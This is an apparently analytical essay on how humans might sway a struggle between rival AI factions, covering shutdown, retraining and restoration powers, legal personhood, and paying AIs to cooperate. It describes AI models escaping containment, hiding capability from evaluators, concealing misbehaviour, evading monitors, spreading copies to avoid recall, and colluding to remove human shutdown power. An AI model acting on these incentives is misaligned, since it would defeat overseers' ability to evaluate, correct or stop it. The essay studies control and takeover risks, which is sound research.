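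The most direct study of such measures, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), is a RAND paper that examined three things the United States might do alone and at short notice against a hostile AI that had spread around the world: set off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, shut down the global internet, or release specialized AI to compete with the hostile one or remove it. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. It is very uncertain how much the explosions would damage the AI, but they could do massive damage to the power and communications that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a war. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete. At best it would contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

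Vermeer judged the nuclear option by whether it would hurt the AI's ability to reach its aims more than humanity's ability to keep responding. A faction could apply the same test and disregard any threat that failed it. But the paper is a preliminary study of a worst case, in which the AI is already everywhere and can run without human maintenance. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and efforts to deter or persuade the AI. A young faction confined to a few known sites would be much more exposed. Vermeer also recommends that governments plan jointly before any crisis, which would make their threats more credible than if they had to improvise a response.

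With two factions, people would also need to know which one to punish. In a RAND exercise, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report, found that identifying the attacker was a key need because the international response depended on it. If faction A could attack people and make it look like faction B's work, a threat to retaliate against the guilty side might even encourage attacks.

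Vermeer thought specialized AI was relatively more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. Such a system might need so much independence to defeat a hostile AI that people could no longer control it. Its advantage would be that people could give it whole data centers, while a hostile AI might have to gather computing power from machines it had hacked. Humans who backed B against A would face nearly the same choice. Their data centers could be decisive, but B would have to be strong and independent enough to win with them, and it would be running them afterward.

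## The power to retrain, restrict or shut down AI systems

An AI company's engineers can halt one of its models from their desks, change how it behaves, or give its processors to another model. Developers and cloud companies hold these powers directly, and governments can use them by giving the companies orders. All these powers depend on working control of the machines, so they would not reach a faction that had taken over its own processors.

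### What an operator could offer

A trained model is stored as its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can copy them, alter them or store them without running them.

| Power | What an operator could do to faction A | What faction B would get |
|---|---|---|
| Cut compute | Give A's processors other work | A weaker rival, and perhaps the processors |
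| Limit access | Block A's models from the internet, software tools or customers | A rival that cannot recruit, hack or earn money |
| Retrain | Train A's models until they pursue other goals | A rival whose members stop working for it |
| Withdraw | Take A's models out of service and store the weights | No rival while the withdrawal lasts |
| Restore and promote | After a failure, repair B's models first and give them A's customers | A head start |

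An operator could also charge A for not doing any of these things.

Moving processors from one faction to the other changes the gap between them by twice as much as adding the same amount to one side. Suppose strength depends on compute alone, and A has 45 units to B's 40. B needs more than 5 units of outside help to overtake A, but a transfer of just over 2.5 units from A would be enough. If both factions grow tenfold, B needs a transfer of just over 25 units, which is still less than 6 percent of A's compute. Operators could therefore decide the contest long after 15 units of direct human help had become too little to change the outcome, as long as they still controlled the processors.

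Humans with this power could also take back what they gave, which a chip seller could not do. The owner of a data center, for example, could lend faction B extra processors for a week and renew the loan only if B kept its side of the bargain.

Factions would probably fear retraining most because, unlike a pause, it may change a model's goals. It could even be worse for a faction than deletion, because the retrained model's abilities would serve somebody else.

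### Why both rivals would want to remove this power

Two factions that need technicians will bid against each other for them, and neither gains if the technicians disappear. But if humans have the power to shut down both factions, both gain from removing that power. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, the winner gets everything, and each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that humans will later shut down the winner. Each then has a 40 percent chance of winning and surviving. If they worked together to disable the shutdown power, each would have a 50 percent chance.

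Humans could break up this common interest by choosing a side. If their backing raised A's chance of winning to 75 percent, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning and surviving, so it would do better to protect the shutdown power than to remove it. B's chance would fall to 20 percent, giving B more reason than before to attack that power. A would also stop protecting it if A thought the risk of a later shutdown was above one in three, because an even contest without humans would then give A a better chance of winning and surviving.

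The power to shut down both factions puts humans in an awkward position as a swing ally. Both factions are their enemies until they commit to one, whereas people who sell their labor get better offers while they stay undecided. Once humans commit, they can no longer play the factions off against each other. Mohseni nonetheless recommends that humans preserve their ability to harm AI's interests for the time when AI no longer needs them.

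Operators might frighten the factions less if they kept the ability to pause models and could prove they had given up the ability to retrain them. But in a contest that might be over in a month, a pause of a week or two could be as bad as defeat.

### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

Companies and governments have already used several of these powers. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model got out of a restricted training environment. The suspension covered training, evaluations and any use of those models with software tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. Work restarted on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

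Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to all the company's research workloads, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system breaks down, so a faction could not keep running just by crashing it.

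The decision to intervene can take much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing in the company's monitoring. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A model might therefore have about an hour to act, or much longer if the monitoring missed the activity. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly count the ability to understand, monitor and interrupt AI as part of control.

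The August document also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, while the company kept its largest planned run on hold. Engineers had reviewed the suspended workloads one by one and were moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. An operator dealing with rival factions could favor one of them through the order in which it resumes workloads.

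Governments can do the same through the companies. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The officials did not need to know where the models ran, because Anthropic obeyed. Nobody was choosing between AI factions in either case, and the models had no organized way to resist.

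Operators may also be unwilling to use a power they have. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. In the same week, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. A developer that stops its own models gives its competitors time to catch up, so a faction could reasonably doubt that the developer would keep them stopped for long.

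A faction that gave humans something in exchange for suspending its rival would also have to check that the suspension was real. OpenAI announced its September pause about five days after it began. It announced on October 23 that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Humans may not be the ones monitoring AI systems for much longer. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Mohseni models the risk by assuming that aligned AIs leave humans a share of resources while misaligned AIs keep everything, and so grow faster unless monitors catch them. Suppose the aligned AIs leave humans 10 percent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take away 40 percent of their resources. Misaligned AIs then lose 20 percent on average, more than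 the 10 percent aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned ones die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned AIs spread, and in this example the misaligned ones take over once they exceed half the population. Monitors from a rival faction might not have this weakness, but they would have their own reasons to make accusations.

### Copies that nobody can recall

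The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, can take down the file but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. It can release a retrained version, but the old one will still work. A government can forbid companies in its own country to run the model, but copies abroad will be unaffected. A closed model would be just as hard to recall if somebody stole its weights, or if the model copied them to machines its developer did not know about.

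Suppose faction A runs on a closed model and faction B on an open one. A's developer can threaten to shut A down, but it cannot offer A a shutdown of B. B has no reason to make concessions to avoid a shutdown that the developer cannot carry out. Human pressure would therefore weigh most on the faction that had stayed where humans could find it, and a closed faction that noticed this would have a reason to spread copies of itself.

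Humans could still weaken B. Each copy needs processors, and running millions of copies would take large data centers, whose owners could refuse to host them. Small numbers of copies on private machines would survive, and might be enough to rebuild the faction.

The same problem makes a halt less useful for protecting what humans already have. In Mohseni's model, people stop developing a more capable AI when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. If they now have 120, on the scale where the pre-AI baseline is 100, and expect only 80 from bargaining with a stronger AI, they are better off stopping and keeping the 120. With two factions, stopping only A leaves B to become the stronger AI, so the 120 is safe only if humans can stop both.

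### Choosing which AI systems to restore

Operators can also offer repair as a service. After a serious failure, someone has to repair and restart an AI system, and humans can choose whose system to repair. Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when this choice makes it advantageous for AI systems to help people in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

Their model consists of *lineages*, families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and so tend to fail together. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, a failure strikes the whole lineage with probability *p*. In normal cycles, a system that spends resources on helping people produces a fraction *c* fewer copies of itself than a self-directed one. After a failure, humans restore helpful systems with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures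 how accurately they tell the two apart, and a value of one half means they are guessing. The model includes no planning or bargaining. The lineages that grow fastest in the long run become the most common.

A lineage of purely self-directed systems does best in normal cycles. If it cannot repair itself and humans restore only helpful systems, though, the first failure wipes it out. A lineage in which a fraction *f* of the systems help people gives up a fraction *cf* of its growth in normal cycles, and after a failure it comes back in proportion to *f*. Because growth compounds, the most successful lineage is the one that maximizes

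*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*),

which gives *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures strike in 2 percent of cycles and helping costs 10 percent of growth, 20 percent of the systems will help people.

In reality, humans make mistakes, and lineages can do some of their own repairs. Let *a* be the lineage's own capacity to recover, divided by the capacity that humans provide. The best share is then

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

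or zero if this is negative. Mistakes and self-repair both lower the share, because they protect systems that have done nothing to earn it. With the same values of *p* and *c*, the formula gives these results.

| Accuracy of human judgment, *s* | Share that help if the lineage cannot repair itself | Self-repair, relative to human help, at which none help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
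| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | None help at any level |

If humans judge with less than about 85.5 percent accuracy, even a lineage that depends on them for every repair gains nothing by helping them. However well humans judge, a lineage stops helping once it can do about a fifth as much to restore itself as they can. Human help would still benefit the lineage at that point, but by less than the lineage would give up to earn it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that these figures depend on how long a cycle lasts.

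Rewards between failures work better. If humans give helpful systems extra resources in normal cycles, and the reward multiplied by 2*s* − 1 is at least *c*, the whole lineage becomes helpful. At 90 percent accuracy (*s* = 0.9), a reward of 12.5 percent covers a cost of 10 percent (*c* = 0.1). A cloud company could provide the reward as cheap compute, though each person would prefer to leave the work of judging AI systems to others.

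Rival factions could compete for humans' help with restoration, as they do for human labor. B would be worse off if humans could no longer restore any faction, unless it expected them always to put A first. But Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown among the failures that can strike a lineage, so the humans offering to restore a lineage could be the ones who caused its failure.

More frequent shutdowns would raise *p*, and with it the share of systems that help, but they could also lead lineages to put more into recovering without people. Lo and Zhao let lineages put part of their growth into their own recovery. In one example, where humans judge with 95 percent accuracy and helping reduces growth by 10 percent, each unit of growth given up to help people yields 9 units of recovery. If a unit put into self-repair yields less than 9, the lineage puts nothing into self-repair and relies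 on humans. If it yields more, the lineage stops helping altogether. The frequency of failures does not affect this choice, only how much growth the lineage puts into the protection it chooses. Frequent shutdowns would therefore make AI systems more helpful while they were bad at repairing themselves, but more able to run without people once they were good at it.

### A growing AI population

Each system's share of human help also shrinks as the AI population grows, if people can do only a fixed amount of restoring. Suppose that a lineage's self-repair is initially worth 1 percent of the human help it gets, that humans judge perfectly, and that *p* and *c* are as before. Helpfulness then stops being a net advantage once the population has grown a little more than twentyfold, even if no system gets better at repairing itself. If the population can keep growing without human help, the change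 is permanent. Otherwise, failures cut the population back from time to time, and helpfulness may return.

How far this applies depends on the kind of repair. Technicians can replace only so many parts in a day, but a software fix can serve every copy at once. Lo and Zhao model the human and AI populations together and treat human help like the software fix. They find that an AI population with no self-repair cannot drive humans to extinction, because its own numbers collapse as people disappear. With enough self-repair it can, and some helpfulness may survive, but not enough to keep the human population from shrinking.

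### Why capable models might hide their ability

Operators can favor helpful systems only if they can recognize them, and AI models have repeatedly concealed misbehavior from their overseers or tampered with the systems that checked them. Lo and Zhao find that harsher penalties may make this worse, because restricting systems that seem self-directed favors real helpfulness only if the penalty is strong enough to discourage self-direction but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes the better strategy. Helpfulness that depends on penalties also fades after humans lift them, unless people keep rewarding it.

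Mohseni reaches a related result about ability. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but a capable AI can pretend to be weak. Evaluators catch the pretense with probability η, and continuing to operate is worth *V* to the AI. The AI gains by pretending if the resulting loss is less than (1 − η)*V*. If *V* is 100 and evaluators catch 30 percent of attempts, the AI would accept a loss of up to 70. If the loss were only 5, evaluators would have to catch at least 95 percent of attempts to remove the incentive.

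An aligned AI that values continuing its work has the same incentive to hide its ability as a misaligned one. Every highly capable AI therefore hides its ability, so humans cannot use the evaluations to learn which AIs are capable, and catching a model hiding its ability does not show that it is misaligned. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common. Humans let a weak-looking model continue because most such models really are weak. If most were strong models hiding their ability, humans would halt them all.

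Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone. OpenAI already uses capability as one trigger. Its August slowdown followed early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, and Astra became subject to its strictest security rules. Astra cannot have hidden its ability completely, since this evidence emerged, but a model that understood the rule might try harder to hide its ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This rule would apply even to a model that seemed weak.

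A rival faction might expose what evaluators had missed. If B's reports raised the chance of catching A from 30 to 96 percent, A would no longer gain by hiding, even at a cost of 5. But B would benefit just as much if humans halted A on false evidence, and humans would have to check B's reports with the same evaluations that had failed to catch A.

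## Legal personhood, property and contracts

An AI company that deletes one of its models breaks no law, because the model is its property. The model cannot own the processors it runs on, sign for a delivery or sue somebody who cheats it. Governments could change this legal status for one faction or both, and companies could promise to pay AI systems without any change in the law.

### What a legal person can do

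*Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, and a legal person need not be human. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post about recent state legislation, explains that corporations can own property, sign contracts and be held liable for harm, though they cannot vote.

If an AI pays a utility in advance for a year of electricity and the utility delivers nothing, the AI cannot sue. If the electricity does arrive, the AI's owner can take it for other uses, since whatever the AI earns or buys belongs to the owner. A person who works for the AI cannot sue it for unpaid wages, because an AI with no legal existence cannot owe any. The worker would have to find a human or company behind the AI to sue instead. Sellers and workers who understand this will demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with the AI.

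A faction without legal personhood could avoid some of the resulting difficulties by working through a company whose human officers did what it asked. But the officers might steal from it, take a bribe from its rival, or confess to a prosecutor. Legal recognition would benefit the faction by however much it gained from no longer needing these officers.

### What recognition is worth in a war

Suppose faction A has a strength of 450 and faction B has 400, and each has enough money to buy 100 more units a year from human sellers at ordinary prices. If courts recognize only B, sellers who cannot sue A might charge it 50% more, so that A's money buys only about 67 units. A's lead of 50 then shrinks by about 33 a year, and B overtakes A after about eighteen months. If courts recognize both factions or neither, A's lead stays at 50.

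The advantage nearly disappears if A can find reliable front companies. If they add only 5 percent to its costs, A can still buy 95 units a year, and B needs more than ten years to catch up. Recognition also works slowly. In a month-long war, it would close less than 3 units of the gap even if A had no front companies.

Legal recognition would also give an AI some protection. Police would guard a recognized owner's data center against human thieves, and a judge could freeze the bank accounts of anyone who stole from it. Neither would do much against an attack by the rival's software.

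### Trade as an alternative to conflict

The best-developed argument for giving AIs legal rights is that doing so could help keep peace between AIs and humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They start from a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining an AI.

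| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have had 3,000 in peace. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but Salib and Goldstein think the order of the payoffs is realistic. A company would rather run a model that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, so it has a reason to replace even a moderately misaligned AI. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

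Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would be a fragile way to prevent war between humans and AIs. Suppose humans can gain 5,000 by exploiting an obedient AI but must by law give 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so there is no war. If exploitation is worth only 3,999, no transfer works, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 and would be left with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that took so much from them, and the AI would know that.

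Contracts, in contrast, can benefit both sides. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small sale, such as a week of computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In the model, each trade gives each side 3 units, and they can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

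This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would only mean that more of them are needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. At one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20 percent a year. A faction that saw a 20 percent chance each year of losing everything to its rival would discount the future by at least that much. Larger or more frequent trades would make up for this, and having a rival would also make it riskier for the faction to attack humans. Still, war shortens the period over which the faction can benefit from trade.

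Even when both sides would gain from trade, each should attack if it expects the other to. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that humans will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by showing AIs that humans intended to trade.

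Salib and Goldstein exclude "high-power" AIs, which could easily defeat humans and would gain nothing from trading with them. Such an AI has an independence (θ) of 1, and humans could not harm it (γ = 0), so granting it rights would make no difference. Because a weaker AI could use its rights to become high-power, Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, unrestricted copying and self-improvement, and they suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or political influence. A faction at war would want money for these purposes, so the legal status they consider safe would be worth much less to it.

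Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and think it plausible that the first human-level AI will have no rivals. If there were two factions, granting rights to both would preserve the incentive to trade but would not help either one win. Granting rights to only one would give it an advantage, but would also give the other a reason to attack the courts.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

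Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it incapable of consciousness, or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four have become law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates Idaho's law to 2022, North Dakota's to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Tennessee's followed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the first three laws prevent government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The state's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

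LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025) describes an Ohio bill that would stop AI systems from owning property and stop organizations from appointing them as managers or staff. The bill had not left its House committee as of March 2026.

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, the main motives for these bills include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep people accountable for the harm AI does. If an AI were a legal person, its maker could blame it for a harm, and the AI might have no money to compensate the victim. A proposal in Kentucky would prevent anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

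*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that a ban on AI personhood adds little, because the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. The post calls the bans premature but accepts that personhood might help AI systems accumulate wealth and power. Salib and Goldstein think that rights would make AIs easier to hold responsible, because a court can fine an AI that owns something. The AI would then be an additional defendant, and anyone else responsible for the harm would remain liable unless the law excused them.

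Humans could still offer recognition despite these statutes, but it would be harder to do so quickly. A governor who wanted to recognize faction B in a crisis would first need the legislature to repeal the ban. Each statute binds only its own state, so a faction could seek recognition in another state or country, much as companies register wherever the rules suit them. That recognition would help it only as far as courts elsewhere honored it, so the places with the most chips, power and money would have the most to offer.

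### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Without legal rights, an AI has to rely on promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines which AIs might accept one. A *schemer* is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and pursues them strategically. An early schemer has less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, by itself or through a later AI. In the paper's fictional example, a model in March 2028 sabotages safety research when it can but never finds a good opportunity to take over. In December the company deploys a more capable successor, which takes over.

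The first model may gain nothing from its successor's victory, because the successor could have quite different goals. The first model could hope that the successor will share its goals or reward it for its help. It could also try to shape the successor in secret, but this could be hard, since its own developers failed to align it even while working openly. Humans are in a better position than the successor to bargain with the first model, because they already exist and can talk to it.

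An AI is most likely to accept a deal if its goals take few resources to satisfy, for example if it wants better treatment of animals or some comfort for itself. An AI that wants as many resources as possible might also accept, because its prospects without a deal are so poor. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future and a 50 percent chance that humans will keep their word, it should accept any promised share of the future above 2 percent. Members of a faction that is losing a war would be in a similar position, but members of the stronger faction would want far more.

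Redwood Research suggests paying AIs through a foundation. An AI company would donate money for a particular AI, and trustees would spend it as the AI wished, within limits. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools made it possible to check whether the AI had kept the agreement. In return, the AI might show how it had evaded its monitors, stop sabotaging research, or reveal security flaws. The foundation can sign contracts even though the AI cannot, but the AI has to trust the trustees more than the company.

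The price could be very low for some AIs. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research group Forethought proposes training AIs to prefer a modest, likely payment to a small chance of an enormous one. Its example is an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This value approaches 1 as wealth grows, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the AI than $1,000. If the AI gives a rebellion a 50 percent chance of success, and failure leaves it with nothing, rebelling is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will really pay, an offer of *x* dollars is worth

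0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)),

which is more than 0.5 when *x* is $394. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about ten cents a day. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe.

Forethought recommends paying every running copy, since the copies might not care about one another's income. At ten cents a day each, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have cost about $70 a day in total, if they had valued money in this way. Forethought advises paying tens to thousands of times the minimum as a margin for error. Even an AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

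The proposal depends on training AIs to be cautious. Developers can train a model on real gambles of up to $1,000 and test it on gambles of $100,000, but they cannot safely test it on a chance to take over the world. Forethought says that in its initial experiments, caution that models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. A misaligned AI could also fake caution during training. Developers would have to train the AI this way before it joined a faction, because they might not have access to it afterward.

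### Why an AI might doubt the offer

A low price does not help if the AI thinks humans are unlikely to pay. In Forethought's example, no sum would be enough if the AI's trust in humans fell from 51 to 49 percent, because rebellion would then offer a better chance of getting something.

AIs have good reasons to doubt human promises. Companies routinely lie to their models in safety tests, and they control nearly everything a model learns about the world. No law forbids defrauding an AI. Negotiating is also risky, because an AI that admits to hidden goals can no longer keep them secret. It may not remember the conversation, while the company keeps a record. Redwood Research regards human credibility as the main obstacle to deals, though it is tentatively optimistic about overcoming it. Humans can offer more to make up for an AI's doubts, but a very large offer is itself hard to believe.

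Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests how a company might earn its models' trust. The company would reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees to be true, and train its models to recognize them. Only a few authorized employees could use the markers, and software would strip them from everything users typed. An officer would review every use each quarter and publish a report. The company would also keep the weights of its deployed models, so it could later compensate any harmed by accepting a fake offer.

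The draft makes two exceptions. Training data may contain false statements between the markers, because models will learn from public discussions of the policy. A company may also test some models with false statements between the markers, if it has taught those models not to rely on them. Forethought acknowledges a harder conflict with ordinary safety testing. Researchers study how models behave in invented situations, which could include invented companies with invented honesty policies. A model that knew this could suspect that the real policy was also invented. If companies stopped such tests, they would know less about the models they were bargaining with.

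A company's policy would also cover only its own models. If faction A ran on one company's model and faction B on another's, B's members might never have learned to recognize the markers used by A's company. Publishing the markers would give other AIs better evidence that the policy was real, but would also make them easier to forge.

Even an honest company might lack the authority to offer what an AI wanted. It could offer money and computing time, but it could not commit a government to sparing a faction's data centers, or bind future generations. A government might well object to a private company making terms with a hostile AI. There may also be little time for a deal. If AI improves very quickly, a model that is too weak for humans to need a deal with it could become too strong to accept one within a few months.

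Rival factions could bid for the same AIs. Forethought expects humans to win, because a cautious AI cares more about whether an offer is believable than about its size. If such an AI sees a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it $394, and at most a 50 percent chance that a rival will keep its promise, it will choose the humans even if the rival offers the whole universe. But the same reasoning favors the rival if the AI trusts it more. If the AI sees a 60 percent chance that the rival will pay, and still a 51 percent chance that humans will, the rival can offer $200 and beat any sum that humans promise. Copies of one model might well trust each other more than a company that had lied to them in thousands of tests.

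### Buying information about a rival

Faction A's members would not need payment to inform on faction B, because they would gain if humans acted against it. They would gain just as much from a successful lie. Humans could discourage lying by requiring a deposit that the informer forfeited if a report proved false. If one false report in ten got past the checks, the deposit would have to exceed a ninth of what the informer expected to gain from a successful lie. If the lie could win the war, no affordable deposit would be large enough to deter an AI that wanted as much as possible. A small deposit might deter a cautious AI, but the AI would have to own something first, which current law does not allow.

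Humans could safely buy easily checked information from either faction, such as a password, a security flaw or the address of a data center where a faction keeps hidden copies. A member's reports about its own faction are also more believable, because they damage its own side, and humans could resell them to the rival.

Secrets suit this kind of trade because humans need only one seller. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the unauthorized message board in July, and any one of them could have revealed it. If each agent had a 1 percent chance of accepting an offer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept would be over 99.9 percent. But copies of one model tend to decide alike, so in practice nearly all might refuse. A faction that feared informers could also tell each member only what it needed to know, though this would make coordination somewhat harder.

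### When courts no longer matter

Courts work by giving orders to people, such as telling a bank to release money, a utility to deliver power or the police to guard a building. Legal recognition is therefore worth less to a faction that buys less from people. Suppose both factions grow tenfold, to 4,500 and 4,000 units, while people can still sell each one only 100 units a year. If courts recognize only B, the smaller faction, the gap still closes by 33 units a year. But the gap is now 500 units, so B needs fifteen years to catch up instead of eighteen months. Once the factions make everything they need, they gain nothing from a legal title.

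Growth also weakens the private promises. An AI that thinks humans are 90 percent likely to pay will stop accepting payment once it thinks a rebellion is more than 90 percent likely to succeed, however cautious it is. Money may lose its use before then, since ten cents a day is worth something to an AI only while it can buy computing time or something else it wants.

The factions might still want a neutral party to enforce agreements between them, and a human court could do this without supplying any goods. They would stop needing the court if they could hold each other to agreements directly, for example by inspecting each other's code. Until then, the court might keep some influence by maintaining a trusted record of who had promised what, provided that each faction believed the other could not influence the court's judges.

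## Popular consent and legitimacy

Like courts, rulers have always relied on large numbers of people who carry out orders without supervision. *Legitimacy* is those people's belief that a ruler has a right to their obedience. An AI faction that wanted to govern people, or to use existing armies and ministries, would need some of this obedience, and humans might be able to trade it.

### Why rulers have needed consent

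In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 residents, and had roughly twice as many informants. Even together, they were far too few to force everyone to go to work, pay their bills and keep the trains running. The government lost control within weeks that autumn, when the crowds grew and the security forces in Leipzig let them march.

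Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler's power comes from other people, who supply labor, skills, money, information and the belief that the ruler deserves obedience. Punishing those who refuse also requires obedient police, judges and prison guards. Sharp therefore held that even a brutal ruler becomes powerless if enough people in enough roles refuse. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* lists the "pillars of support" on which every autocrat depends, including the military, the police, business elites, state media and civil servants.

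In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), the social scientist Brian Martin objected that Sharp's picture of one ruler and many subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism and bureaucracy. A tax clerk may despise the government but need the salary, and if the clerk quits, the office hires another. The clerk's obedience is hardly a free choice, and one person achieves little by withdrawing it. Martin still thought Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories. His objection also applies to AI factions, since one that controlled people's jobs or bank accounts could keep their obedience without their approval.

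### The record of civil resistance

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the idea with data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth had expected violence to work better, but the nonviolent campaigns succeeded almost twice as often.

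*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. It counts a campaign as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

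The difference remains after accounting for the type of regime, its military capacity and how harshly it responds. Chenoweth attributes it to size and variety. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so more of their members have relatives or customers in the police and ministries. Security forces in Serbia refused to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. White business owners in South Africa began to speak up for the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Campaigns therefore win mostly by getting the people a ruler depends on to withdraw their support, and mass protest is a means to that.

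Nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often. They won more than 40 percent of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and 65 percent of the time in the 1990s. Since 2010 they have won less than 34 percent of the time, and violent campaigns have won 8 percent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page of the Harvard group that Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers a different set of movements, so it does not contradict the success rate for nonviolent campaigns.

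Chenoweth's 2020 article blamed the movements more than the regimes for the movements' declining success. At their peaks, campaigns drew an average of 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010. The later campaigns relied on demonstrations, which are easy to call on social media, and neglected strikes, which do more damage. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025) attributes the decline at least partly to technology that has strengthened autocratic governments. Movements can correct poor organization, but if the cause is technology, better AI will probably make matters worse. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian 2026) reports that activists and researchers at a workshop agreed that authoritarian governments were already building AI into surveillance and persuasion.

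### Which of these needs an AI ruler would have

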